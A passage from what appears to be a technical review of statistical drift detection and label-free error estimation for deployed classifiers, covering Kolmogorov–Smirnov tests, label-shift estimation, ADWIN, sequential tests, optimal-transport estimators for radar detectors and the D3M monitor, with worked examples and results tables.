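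$$D = \sup_z \bigl|F_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - F_{\mathrm{field}}(z)\bigr|$$

If 60 per cent of the reference images have a pedestrian probability of 0.1 or less, but only 48 per cent of the field images do, D is at least 0.12.

Two batches from the same source also differ a little by chance. With *n* reference images, *m* field images and an accepted false alarm rate α, the test signals a change when D exceeds approximately

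$$D_{\mathrm{crit}} = \sqrt{-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{\alpha}{2}}\;\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

A classifier with ten classes needs ten tests. If each had a false alarm rate of 5 per cent and they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40 per cent. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the accepted overall rate by the number of tests, which gives 0.5 per cent for each. This keeps the overall rate at or below 5 per cent even if the tests depend on each other. They do here, because the softmax probabilities of an image add up to 1.

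For α = 0.005 the first square root is 1.73, so the critical distance is about 0.17 with 200 images per side and about 0.08 with 1,000. The test would miss the pedestrian gap of 0.12 in the smaller batches but detect it in the larger ones.

### Estimating the new mix of classes

The method comes from the work of Lipton and colleagues on label shift. Because the appearance of each class stays the same, a fixed classifier keeps making each kind of mistake at its old rate. If p is the reference distribution, q the field distribution and ŷ the predicted class, it follows that

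$$q(\hat y = i) = \sum_j p(\hat y = i \mid y = j)\,q(y = j)$$

The left side comes from counting predictions in the field, and the mistake rates p(ŷ = i | y = j) come from labelled reference data. The only unknowns are the new class shares q(y = j), so engineers can solve for them without new labels.

Suppose Lipton and colleagues' pneumonia classifier flags 60 per cent of patients with pneumonia and 0.04 per cent of other patients. In August, when 0.1 per cent of patients have pneumonia, it flags about 0.1 per cent of X-rays. In January it flags 5 per cent. Solving 0.05 = 0.6q + 0.0004(1 − q) gives q = 0.083, so about 8 per cent of patients now have pneumonia. This fits Lipton and colleagues' suspicion that the true rate would be above 5 per cent.

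The calculation fails if the classifier can't tell the classes apart. If it flagged 60 per cent of both sick and healthy patients, it would flag 60 per cent of any mix of the two. Otherwise, as long as the training data contained every class, the distribution of predictions changes exactly when the mix of classes changes, so testing the outputs is enough to detect a change in the mix. It also avoids comparing images with thousands of pixels, where statistical tests lose power quickly. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Lipton and colleagues removed half of the fives from part of the data. The test on outputs was more likely to detect this than a leading test on the images themselves.

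Without the label-shift assumption, a change in the outputs still means that the inputs have changed, but the inputs can also change without affecting the outputs. The estimate of the class mix can also be badly wrong. If a new scanner makes the classifier flag more healthy patients as having pneumonia, the formula will wrongly show a rise in pneumonia cases.

### Ten image shifts and eight batch sizes

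In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested the method on other kinds of shift. They used two standard ten-class collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They added noise to the images, rotated, moved and enlarged them, removed part of one class, or made tiny changes designed to fool the classifier. Most shifts affected 10, 50 or 100 per cent of the images, and batches ranged from 10 to 10,000 images.

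They also varied what the tests compared. One alternative to the softmax outputs was a *domain classifier*, a network trained to tell reference images from field images. If it does better than chance on images it was not trained on, the batches differ. Another was the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which compares the average similarity of images within each batch with that of images from different batches, using all the numbers at once. The table gives the share of shifts detected at an overall false alarm rate of 5 per cent.

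| Data compared | Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probabilities | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Codes from an untrained autoencoder | MMD | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Codes from an untrained autoencoder | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Raw pixels | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Predicted class only | Chi-squared | 22% | 46% | 57% |
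| Domain classifier's accuracy | Binomial | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Softmax probabilities performed best overall, even though most of these shifts violate the assumption behind the method. They are also convenient to use because a deployed classifier already computes them. Much of this advantage is lost with a sealed product that returns only the predicted class, where detection at 1,000 images is 46 per cent instead of 70.

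Pure label shift, the case for which Lipton and colleagues designed the method, was among the hardest to detect because it often changes the classifier's outputs by less than the critical distance. Removing one of ten equally common classes entirely changes the distribution of that class's output by about 0.10, which is below the critical distance for 200 images per side but above it for 1,000. Removing half the class changes it by about 0.05, which takes roughly 2,500 images per side to detect, and removing a tenth changes it by less than 0.01, which is too small to detect even with 10,000. The test should therefore detect about a third of these shifts at 1,000 images and two thirds at 10,000, and Rabanser and colleagues measured 40 and 70 per cent. A test on 200 images could miss a fault that made every pedestrian disappear from a ten-class stream.

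Some of the detected shifts were harmless. In a collection of objects photographed from all sides, the test correctly distinguished front views from back views, but the classifier was equally accurate on both. The test also detected a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, because the sixes in one lean slightly more to the right. To separate harmful from harmless shifts, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that the domain classifier considers most typical of the new data and checking the model's accuracy on those. This still requires some labels, but far fewer than checking the whole batch.

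### Chest X-rays before and after COVID-19

In March 2020, COVID-19 caused a large drift in hospital data that was real rather than simulated. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. Their classifier estimated the probability of 14 findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. They tested for drift in these 14 outputs, in 512 numbers from an autoencoder, and in both together, using MMD instead of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test each time. To judge whether a difference was larger than chance would produce, they repeatedly shuffled the images between the two batches being compared and counted how often the shuffled batches differed as much as the real ones.

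To test for drift during the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers compared 500 X-rays from one 30-day period with 500 from a later period, with a 30-day gap between them. When the pandemic kept patients with other conditions away, they lengthened the periods until they had enough images. The combined test detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, each with a delay. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the findings, hardly changed.

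Some of the delay comes from this design, since a batch collected over 30 days or more contains few changed images at first. The reference batch also moves forward in time with the field batch, so the test measures change relative to a month or two earlier, not relative to the training data. The end of the wave may have counted as drift because the reference batch by then contained COVID-19 patients. An equally large change spread over several years could go undetected.

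Kore and colleagues conclude that a model's performance is a poor proxy for data drift. That is true, but a hospital mostly needs to know whether drift is a good sign of lost performance. The stable AUROC could mean either that the drift did no harm or that the measurement could not detect the harm. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the classifier could have missed every case of it without any fall in AUROC. Software also extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can distort such labels. Averaging hides changes as well. When they simulated a change in the mix of hospital sites, the average scores changed by less than 3 per cent, while the scores for some individual findings changed more.

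They simulated other drifts by replacing part of a field batch of 4,000 X-rays with images of one group of patients. The combined test detected the change when 5 per cent of the batch was replaced with images of patients aged 18 to 35, but it needed 30 per cent for patients over 65. These percentages exaggerate the difference, because the smaller replacement nearly doubled the share of young adults, from 6 to 11 per cent, while the larger one raised the share of older patients from 62 to about 73 per cent.

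The test's sensitivity depended heavily on batch size. With 4,000 images per side, it detected extra male patients once they made up 40 per cent of the batch. If half of all patients are men, that means the share of men rose from 50 to 70 per cent. With 500 images, the size used in the COVID-19 test, it never detected the change. A small clinic may need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

A drift alarm can still be useful when it prompts a hospital to recheck its model. Kore and colleagues give an example in which regular checks miss a rise in wrong alerts. Each month a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women, the same proportions as among its patients, and finds 7 wrong alerts among the men and 2 among the women, or 9 per cent overall. If nine in ten patients are later women, the true rate rises to about 19 per cent, but the hospital still measures 9 per cent because it keeps sampling 90 men and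 10 women. (The article prints 9.8 and 23 per cent, which do not match its own counts.) A drift test would show that the sample no longer resembles the hospital's patients.

### Alarms from hidden features and from outputs

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) compared a white-box and a black-box drift test on two public chest X-ray networks. They altered images in 30 ways, including blur, noise and rotation, and compared 200 altered images with 200 reference images. The white-box test, which used the network's last hidden layer, raised an alarm for 97 per cent of the alterations. The black-box test, which used five outputs, raised one for 52 per cent. Both tests rarely raised alarms on unaltered images.

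The higher rate does not make the white-box test better at finding errors. The last layer turns a list *h* of 1,024 hidden values into outputs *z* = W*h* + *b*. If a change δ in the hidden values satisfies Wδ = 0, then

$$W(h+\delta)+b = Wh+b$$

and the outputs stay exactly the same. Because the layer has far fewer outputs than inputs, most directions in the hidden space have this property. Badea and colleagues added six such changes artificially. The test on hidden values raised an alarm every time and the test on outputs never did, while all the network's predictions stayed the same. The white-box alarms were correct detections of drift but false alarms about errors.

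Badea and colleagues also tested whether a larger shift meant more harm. Their main measure of harm was the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true labels. The shift in the average output probabilities predicted the rise in this score with about half the error of a simple baseline, while shifts in the hidden values did no better than the baseline. But the Brier score is itself computed from the output probabilities, which favours the black-box metric. When they measured harm as a loss of AUROC, a metric based on the hidden values did best. The two networks were also weak, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71. Tests on two further networks, with AUROCs of about 0.77, confirmed that internal changes can set off alarms without affecting the outputs.

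### SafeML: the distance itself as a confidence metric

With 10,000 images in each sample and ten classes, the critical distance is 0.024, so a significance test raises an alarm at a trivial difference of 0.03. The distance itself can instead serve as the confidence metric, with a threshold based on how much change is tolerable.

Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020) introduced SafeML, which collects field data in a buffer and measures how far the data's cumulative distributions lie from those of trusted training data. If the distance is small, SafeML accepts the classifier's decisions. Otherwise, it calls for an operator. *Keep your Distance* (2022) describes an added check that the distance is larger than chance would produce, and cites evidence that accuracy falls as the distance grows. According to *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*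 (2025), a later version measures distances in the network's last layer and hidden features, which makes it a white-box method.

A threshold on distance works only as well as distance predicts accuracy. Engineers have to learn how the two are related from past shifts, and that relation may not hold for a new one. In Rabanser and colleagues' test, the front and back views were clearly different, but the difference did not reduce the classifier's accuracy.

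### Dropout uncertainty and detection delay

Tests on fixed batches force engineers to choose the batch size in advance. ADWIN, a change detector that Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, adjusts the size itself. It keeps a window of recent values and, as new ones arrive, looks for a point that divides the window into an older and a newer part with different averages. In its simplest form, for values between 0 and 1, it signals a change when the averages differ by more than

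$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\delta}}$$

Here n₀ and n₁ are the lengths of the two parts, and δ sets the sensitivity. ADWIN then discards the older part.

The *detection delay* is the number of inputs, or the time, between the start of a drift and the alarm. Suppose ADWIN has 1,000 values from normal operation and δ is 0.002. If the average then jumps by 0.3, the alarm comes after about 90 new values. If it jumps by only 0.15, the alarm comes after about 500, which is 25 seconds for a camera with 20 frames a second.

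Engineers originally used ADWIN to track a model's error rate, which requires labels. In *Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty*, Baier, Schlör and colleagues (2021) used it to track uncertainty from MC-Dropout instead, which makes the monitor white-box. After each alarm, they obtained labels for recent data and retrained the model.

They measured detection delay on two artificial data streams, where they knew when each drift began:

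| Stream | Detector | Average delay | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | MC-Dropout with ADWIN | 133 inputs | 0 |
| Friedman | Kolmogorov–Smirnov on inputs | 66 inputs | 17 |
| Mixed | MC-Dropout with ADWIN | 247 inputs | 0 |
| Mixed | Kolmogorov–Smirnov on inputs | 50 inputs | 11 |

Neither detector missed a real drift. The test on inputs was faster but also reacted to changes that did not affect the relation between inputs and labels. Baier and colleagues had tuned both detectors on data that contained one drift, and a new system may not have such data.

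Only one of their ten real data streams consists of camera images, taken by a webcam near the Rialto Bridge in Venice as the weather and light changed. They scored the classifier by its *Matthews correlation*, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. It was 0.534 without retraining, 0.561 with 14 retrainings at equal intervals, and 0.583 when the uncertainty alarms determined the timing. It was also 0.583 when the test on inputs timed the same number of retrainings. On the other seven classification streams, the uncertainty alarms did better than all the alternatives that used equally few labels.

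Winter, Jourdan and colleagues then tested whether ADWIN needs MC-Dropout in *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023). They ran ADWIN on five kinds of uncertainty estimates across seven real data streams. The entropy of ordinary softmax outputs, a black-box metric, did about as well as MC-Dropout or an ensemble. One method was much better calibrated than the rest but not clearly better at timing the retraining. This makes sense because ADWIN only needs the metric's average to move when the data change, so a metric that is always too confident can still work.

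The comparison is indirect because it measures the classifier after retraining, not the alarms themselves, and retraining on fresh labels can help at almost any time. Winter and colleagues compared retraining at the best-calibrated method's alarms with the same number of evenly spaced retrainings. Retraining at the alarms did better on three streams, worse on two, and about the same on the other two, including the Rialto webcam.

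### Neighbouring video frames are not independent

All the thresholds above assume that the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, and video badly violates this assumption. Suppose a car waits at a red light for ten seconds and its camera records 200 nearly identical frames. The classifier gives nearly the same pedestrian probability for each, so F_field jumps from 0 to 1 at a single value. The largest gap between this step and the reference distribution is at least about 0.5, however varied the reference images are. The critical distance for 200 images per side is 0.17, so the test raises an alarm at almost every long red light.

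Shuffling frames between batches, as the MMD test does, doesn't help, because it also requires the frames to be interchangeable. X-rays have a milder form of the problem. Kore and colleagues had about three images per patient, and several images of one patient in a batch carry less information than the same number from different patients. Rabanser and colleagues left correlated data as an open question. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) proposes a faster test that compares many small batches, but it also requires independent data points.

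Engineers can sample frames less often, such as once every ten seconds. These frames are much closer to independent, but collecting 200 of them takes 33 minutes, so detection takes far longer. Engineers can also set the threshold by measuring the distance between the reference set and many complete ten-second stretches of normal driving, including stops at red lights. This gives a realistic false alarm rate, but smaller drifts go undetected because the threshold is higher.

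### Tests that allow continuous monitoring

Even with independent data, a monitor that repeats its test will eventually raise a false alarm. If each test has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 tests is 64 per cent. At that rate, a car that tested every ten seconds would have about 18 false alarms an hour, while a hospital that tested once a month would have one every 20 months on average.

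*Sequential tests* control the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, however often one checks the result. Solozobov points to two related kinds as promising for deployed AI systems, *e-processes* and *conformal test martingales*. Both work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. For example, a test can start with a capital of 1 and rank each new uncertainty value among the earlier ones. It multiplies the capital by 1.5 if the value falls in the upper half, and by 0.5 otherwise. Without drift, both outcomes are equally likely, so the game is fair and the capital has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100. A test that raises an alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever raising a false one.

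If a drift puts 80 per cent of new values in the upper half, the capital typically grows by about 20 per cent per input and reaches 100 after some 25 inputs. But the capital tends to shrink during normal operation, and after 200 inputs without drift, the same drift would take around 180 inputs to detect. Practical versions therefore adjust the bets or restart the game from time to time. Restarting gives up the lifetime guarantee and limits only how often false alarms occur.

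Badea and colleagues cite two newer methods that build on this idea. WATCH uses a weighted form of these bets to adapt to some changes and give more information about their cause. In the other, the bets are on estimated errors instead of on any change in the data, which is closer to what an operator needs to know.

Sequential tests correct for repeated looks but not for correlated frames. If the view at the red light happens to give an uncertainty in the upper half, every bet wins, and the capital passes 100 after 12 frames, or about half a second. Betting only once per scene would largely avoid this, but at one bet a minute, collecting the 25 inputs needed to detect the drift would take 25 minutes.

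## Estimating error without labels: radar detectors and the D3M monitor

Several methods try to estimate the model's error rate from its outputs on unlabelled field data, rather than only testing for a change. If the estimate is accurate, an operator can ignore a drift that leaves the error rate at 3 per cent and react to one that raises it to 20.

### Three estimates from the same confidence scores

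The simplest methods start from the maximum softmax probability, written here as c(x) for an input *x*. *Average confidence* (AC) takes this number at face value. For N field inputs, the estimated error rate is

$$E_{\mathrm{AC}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-c(x_i)\bigr)$$

If the model's average confidence in the field is 0.85, its estimated error rate is 15 per cent. This estimate is right if the model is calibrated on the field data, but nobody can check that calibration without labels.

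*Difference of confidences* (DoC) uses labelled validation data from nominal conditions to correct for overconfidence. It starts from the error rate measured there, E_val, and adds the drop in average confidence:

$$E_{\mathrm{DoC}} = E_{\mathrm{val}} + \bigl(\bar c_{\mathrm{val}} - \bar c_{\mathrm{field}}\bigr)$$

Suppose the model's average confidence on the validation data is 0.94 but it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, so it is overconfident by 4 points. If its average confidence falls to 0.85 in the field, the estimated error is 10 + 9 = 19 per cent. This is correct as long as the model is still overconfident by exactly 4 points.

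*Average thresholded confidence* (ATC) counts low scores instead of averaging them. Engineers choose a cut-off *t* so that the share of validation scores below it equals the validation error rate. The estimate is then the share of field scores below the same cut-off:

$$E_{\mathrm{ATC}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\bigl[c(x_i)<t\bigr]$$

When the validation error is 10 per cent, the cut-off is set so that 10 per cent of validation scores fall below it. If 23 per cent of field scores fall below the same cut-off, the estimated field error is 23 per cent.

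Some inputs below the cut-off may be predicted correctly, and some errors may score above it. Among 1,000 validation inputs there are 100 errors and 100 low scores, but perhaps only 60 of the errors have low scores. The other 40 errors have high scores, and 40 correct predictions have low scores. The estimate is right only because these two groups are the same size. If drift makes the model confidently wrong more often, the number of high-scoring errors grows and the estimate is too low.

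The three methods give 15, 19 and 23 per cent for the same field data, and without labels there is no way to tell which is closest.

### Why a confident radar detector can be badly wrong

A marine radar sends out pulses, and a detector decides from the echoes whether a patch of sea contains a target such as a ship. Waves also return echoes, known as *sea clutter*, which change with the weather. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies how well one can estimate a neural detector's error rate as the clutter changes.

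They trace the failure of average confidence to *pseudo-label shift*, a mismatch between the classes the detector reports and the classes that are really there. If q̂ₖ is the share of inputs that the detector assigns to class *k* and qₖ is the true share, the mismatch is

$$d_{\mathrm{PL}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \bigl|\hat q_k - q_k\bigr|$$

The true error rate is at least the difference between the share of patches that contain a target and the share in which the detector reports one. If half of the patches contain a target but the detector reports one in only 20 per cent, it must be wrong on at least 30 per cent. Yet if its confidence is 0.95 on every patch, the error estimated from its average confidence is 5 per cent.

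Zang and colleagues prove that average confidence measures the distance between the detector's probabilities and its own predicted labels, and that no other set of labels would give a smaller distance. They conclude that the method underestimates the error, but this does not always follow. A detector that is always right with a confidence of 0.6 has no errors but an estimated error of 40 per cent. The estimate is certain to be too low only when it is below the pseudo-label shift, as in the example with 5 and 30 per cent.

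### Matching the outputs to the training labels

Their correction, *probabilistic optimal transport* (POT), compares the outputs with labels in the proportions of the training data. It takes one such label for each input and pairs labels with inputs as cheaply as possible. The cost of a pair is one minus the probability that the detector gave to that label. If π(i) is the label paired with input *i*, the estimate is

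$$E_{\mathrm{POT}} = \min_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-p_{i,\pi(i)}\bigr)$$

For example, a detector trained on data in which half the patches contained a target might process ten patches of sea and report a target in two and clutter in eight, each with a confidence of 0.95. Matching the training proportion requires five "target" labels, so three must go to patches where the detector gave a target a probability of only 0.05. Each of these three assignments adds 0.95 to the total and each of the other seven adds 0.05. The total is 3.2 over ten patches, so the estimated error is 32 per cent. If five of the patches contain a target and the detector missed three of them, the true error is 30 per cent.

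A second version, TPOT, counts high-cost pairs instead of averaging the costs, as ATC does with confidence. Engineers choose a cut-off so that the share of validation pairs with at least that cost equals the validation error. The share of field pairs that reach the cut-off is then the estimated error. In the example, any cut-off between 0.05 and 0.95 gives an estimate of 30 per cent, because three pairs in ten reach it. Counting limits the effect of a few extreme costs. Zang and colleagues prove that POT's estimate is never less than half the pseudo-label shift, so it cannot be close to zero when that shift is large, but they have no such proof for TPOT.

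The method depends on the true mix of classes staying the same. If the ten patches really contained only two targets, the detector would have made no mistakes, but POT would still estimate an error of 32 per cent.

This reverses Lipton and colleagues' assumption for label shift. When their classifier's pneumonia predictions rise from 0.1 to 5 per cent, they conclude that the disease has become more common. Under POT's assumption that the disease is as common as before, about 5 per cent of the predictions must be wrong. Both conclusions fit the same outputs, so choosing between them requires outside knowledge, such as whether it is flu season.

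### Seventy-one recordings of the sea

Zang and colleagues tested the estimators on 71 recordings made over three days in November 2022 by a radar at Yantai, on the Chinese coast. Each lasts about 65 seconds, and the sea ranged from fairly calm to rough. They trained eight detectors, each on a single recording, and ran each on the other 70, which gave 560 cases with a known error rate.

They sorted the cases into bands by true error rate, averaged the estimation error within each band, and then averaged across the bands. The table gives this final average in percentage points. Importance re-weighting, another baseline, measures the validation error at each confidence level and weights each level by how common it is in the field.

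| Estimator | Target or clutter | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Importance re-weighting | 32.0 | 36.0 |
| Difference of confidences | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| POT | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| TPOT | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The confidence-based estimates were least accurate when the detector made the most errors, which is when an operator most needs a warning. Weighting the bands equally emphasises these cases, so if most recordings had a low error rate, average confidence would typically be off by much less than 32 points.

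The recordings also suit POT's central assumption. Two of the four types of target were steel buoys and one was a simulated echo, so the share of patches with a target probably varied little, whereas on a busy shipping route it could change from hour to hour.

A simple count of reported targets, compared with the training data, might have done nearly as well, because POT amounts to this when a detector is very confident. Zang and colleagues did not test such a count, so it is unclear how much the optimal matching adds.

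Some errors leave the mix of predictions unchanged. If the detector mistakes ten buoys for ships and ten ships for buoys, the totals are the same as if it had made no mistakes. Zang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not identify such errors.

### Predictions that collapse onto a few classes

Image classifiers have the same problem. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, explain that a classifier under drift often predicts a few classes too often while remaining confident in each prediction. They compared 12 label-free metrics on several image collections and found that those combining confidence with the spread of predictions over classes generally followed accuracy best. The most reliable was the *nuclear norm*. With the softmax outputs for *n* images and *k* classes as the rows of a matrix P, it is

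$$\frac{\lVert P\rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}}$$

where ‖P‖₊, written with a star in the formula, is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Take four images and two classes. If the classifier is certain of every answer and predicts each class twice, the value is 1. If it is certain but always predicts the same class, the value drops to 0.71, although its average confidence is still 1. If it gives both classes a probability of 0.5 every time, the value is 0.5.

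The nuclear norm tracks accuracy but is not an error rate, so engineers need labelled examples of earlier drifts to convert it into one. It is also less reliable when some classes are much rarer than others, because even correct predictions are then spread unevenly across the classes.

### Rare classes need their own correction

Perception models often have to deal with rare classes, such as cyclists among road users or lesion pixels in a brain scan. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that a model's confidence is wrong in opposite directions for rare and common classes. For example, a network trained on few bicycles tends to mistake bicycles for motorcycles but rarely the reverse, so it is too confident when it predicts "motorcycle" and not confident enough when it predicts "bicycle".

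Suppose a network predicts "motorcycle" for 900 of 1,000 validation images, with an average confidence of 0.98, and "bicycle" for the other 100, with an average confidence of 0.70. Both kinds of prediction are right 90 per cent of the time. The average confidence over all the images is 0.952, which is 0.052 above the accuracy, so the difference of confidences method lowers every score by 0.052. The average for "motorcycle" becomes 0.928, slightly above the true accuracy of 0.90, and the average for "bicycle" becomes 0.648, far below it. If half of the predictions in the field are "bicycle", the estimated accuracy is only 79 per cent, even if both kinds are still right 90 per cent of the time.

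MOVAL, a tool from Li and colleagues, computes a separate correction for each predicted class. In this example, it lowers "motorcycle" scores by 0.08 and raises "bicycle" scores by 0.20, which gives the correct 90 per cent. The tool can also use a separate ATC cut-off or calibration temperature for each class.

The researchers tested this on two sets of everyday photographs with artificially rare classes and on images of skin lesions, training on one lesion collection and testing on seven from other institutions. Averaged over the estimation methods, separate corrections reduced the error in estimated accuracy only from 6.6 to 5.8 points. They reduced the error in the estimated F1 score more, from 21.3 to 14.0 points, because this score is calculated for each class and weights rare and common classes equally. For outlining organs and lesions in three-dimensional MRI scans, the error fell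 from 15.4 to 4.7.

An error of 14 points is still large for a safety decision. Estimates of precision were off by 27 points even with separate corrections, and Li and colleagues advise against relying on these estimates alone. When the test images came only from the two rarest classes, the error in estimated accuracy fell from 27.0 to 21.7 points. A large error is expected here because a correction learned when most "motorcycle" predictions were right no longer works when every image labeled "motorcycle" by the model actually shows a bicycle.

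MOVAL is mainly for changes in how images are made, such as a new scanner. Li and colleagues say that for good results, the meaning of the labels and the patient population should stay the same, and the mix of classes should be similar.

### Using logits instead of probabilities

Softmax discards some of the information in the logits. The logits (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) give identical probabilities, although the network may make mistakes more often near one set of logits than near the other. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates accuracy directly from the logits.

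Their method places a number of *anchors* among the logits of the validation data. Each anchor has a position **a**ⱼ, a strength pⱼ and a reach that shrinks as vⱼ grows. Anchors with a positive strength mark regions where predictions tend to be right, and those with a negative strength mark regions where they tend to be wrong. For an input with logits **z**, the estimated probability of a correct prediction is

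$$P(\text{correct}) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Bigl(\sum_j p_j\,\exp\bigl(-v_j^2\,\mathrm{dist}(\mathbf z,\mathbf a_j)^2\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, used here as the probability that the network's answer is right. Training adjusts the anchors until these probabilities fit the known right and wrong answers in the validation data. The average probability over the field inputs is the estimated accuracy. If an input lies far from every anchor, the method treats the network's answer as a random guess and sets its probability to one divided by the number of classes.

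The distance Liu and colleagues propose loses differences in magnitude, which is their own criticism of softmax. It depends only on the angle between two lists of logits, so (2, 1, 0) and (6, 3, 0) receive the same estimate, even though their softmax confidences are 0.67 and 0.95. Ignoring magnitude may help against overconfidence, but that is not the advantage they describe.

The table gives the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points. Confidence optimal transport, a method from 2023, uses the same calculation as POT.

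| Test images | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC | Confidence optimal transport | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected photographs) | 4.8 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-100C (artificially corrupted photographs) | 9.5 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| MNIST-M (digits on coloured backgrounds) | 13.3 | 13.4 | 13.6 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
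| Office-31 (objects from different image sources) | 38.7 | 34.5 | 41.6 | 11.4 | 7.8 |

No method was best on every dataset. ATC was very accurate on newly collected photographs such as ImageNetV2 but off by more than 40 points on Office-31. ALSA was more consistent, with an error below 10 points on every dataset. An engineer cannot know in advance whether a new drift will resemble ImageNetV2 or Office-31.

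### D3M: how far could an equally good model disagree?

An operator may only need a warning when the error rate has risen, not its exact value. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor for this called D3M. Many different models can fit the same training data. If they all make the same predictions on the field data, the training data probably determine those predictions well. The deployed model may be wrong if some of them strongly disagree with it.

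D3M works in three steps:

1. **Training.** Engineers train the network with a Bayesian last layer, which gives a probability distribution over the logits instead of one fixed list. The deployed model predicts the class with the highest average probability.
2. **Calibration.** The software draws a batch of *m* reference inputs and samples K alternative sets of predictions from the last layer. For each set, it computes the share of inputs on which the sampled class ŷ differs from the deployed model's class ȳ, and it keeps the largest share. It repeats this for many batches.
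3. **Deployment.** The software does the same with a batch of field inputs and raises an alarm if the largest disagreement reaches a high quantile of the reference values.

In symbols, the metric is

$$\phi = \max_{k\le K}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\bigl[\hat y_i^{(k)}\neq \bar y_i\bigr]$$

and the alarm threshold is the (1 − α) quantile, where α is the accepted false alarm rate. Suppose engineers draw 1,000 reference batches of 50 inputs each, and the largest disagreement is below 12 per cent in 900 of them. For α = 0.10, the threshold is then 12 per cent. If one sampled set of predictions differs from the deployed model on 9 of 50 field inputs, the disagreement is 18 per cent and the monitor raises an alarm.

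D3M is a white-box method because it needs a special last layer, but it doesn't need the training data or any retraining during operation. Detectron, its closest competitor, needs both because it trains new models to disagree on each batch.

The published procedure is closer to average confidence than to a comparison of rival models. The software samples the logits separately for each input, so the predictions in a set do not all come from the same alternative layer. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the samples mostly agreed with the deployed model, so they draw each class at random from temperature-scaled softmax probabilities.

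At a temperature of 1, the chance that such a draw differs from the deployed model's prediction is exactly one minus the model's confidence, so the expected disagreement over a batch equals the average-confidence estimate of the error rate. Taking the largest of K values adds some random variation, and other temperatures change the scale. D3M therefore mainly tests whether confidence has fallen since calibration. Like the difference of confidences, it tolerates constant overconfidence but misses errors that the model makes with its usual confidence.

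### What the guarantee covers

Nguyen and colleagues' guarantees apply to an idealised two-class version of the monitor, which searches every classifier that fits the training distribution about as well as the deployed one. The researchers assume that the rule linking inputs to correct labels has not changed. If no classifier in this set disagrees with the deployed model more in the field than on the training distribution, the false alarm rate is at most slightly above α. If the largest disagreement in the set has risen, the monitor will almost certainly detect the rise, given enough training and field data.

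Some situations fall between these two cases. Suppose one classifier disagrees on 2 per cent of training inputs and 10 per cent of field inputs, while another disagrees on 12 and 3 per cent. The first classifier's increase is a warning sign, but the monitor raises no alarm because the larger of the two rates has fallen from 12 to 10 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues prove that more field data do not solve this problem. A more accurate deployed model makes it less likely, because fewer classifiers fit the training data equally well.

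Under the theory, a shift also counts as "deteriorating" when disagreement rises, even if the deployed model is still right. The paper tries to address this by proving that a rise in disagreement of at least 2(κ + ε) implies a higher error rate, where κ limits how much the probability of any event can differ between training and field data, and ε is a small error rate. But disagreement between two classifiers is such an event, so it cannot rise by more than κ. The condition can therefore never hold, and the theory does not show that an alarm means the error rate has risen. A real rise in errors does imply disagreement with at least one good classifier, the true rule, provided the network could have learned it.

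### Harmful and harmless drift in practice

Nguyen and colleagues first tested D3M on three drifts known to reduce accuracy: heart patients from different hospitals, the CIFAR-10.1 photographs, and tissue images from Camelyon17, where staining and imaging differ between hospitals. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm at an accepted false alarm rate of 10 per cent.

| Method | Heart disease, 50 inputs | CIFAR-10.1, 50 inputs | Camelyon17, 50 inputs | Camelyon17, 10 inputs |
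|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% | 89% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% | 97% |
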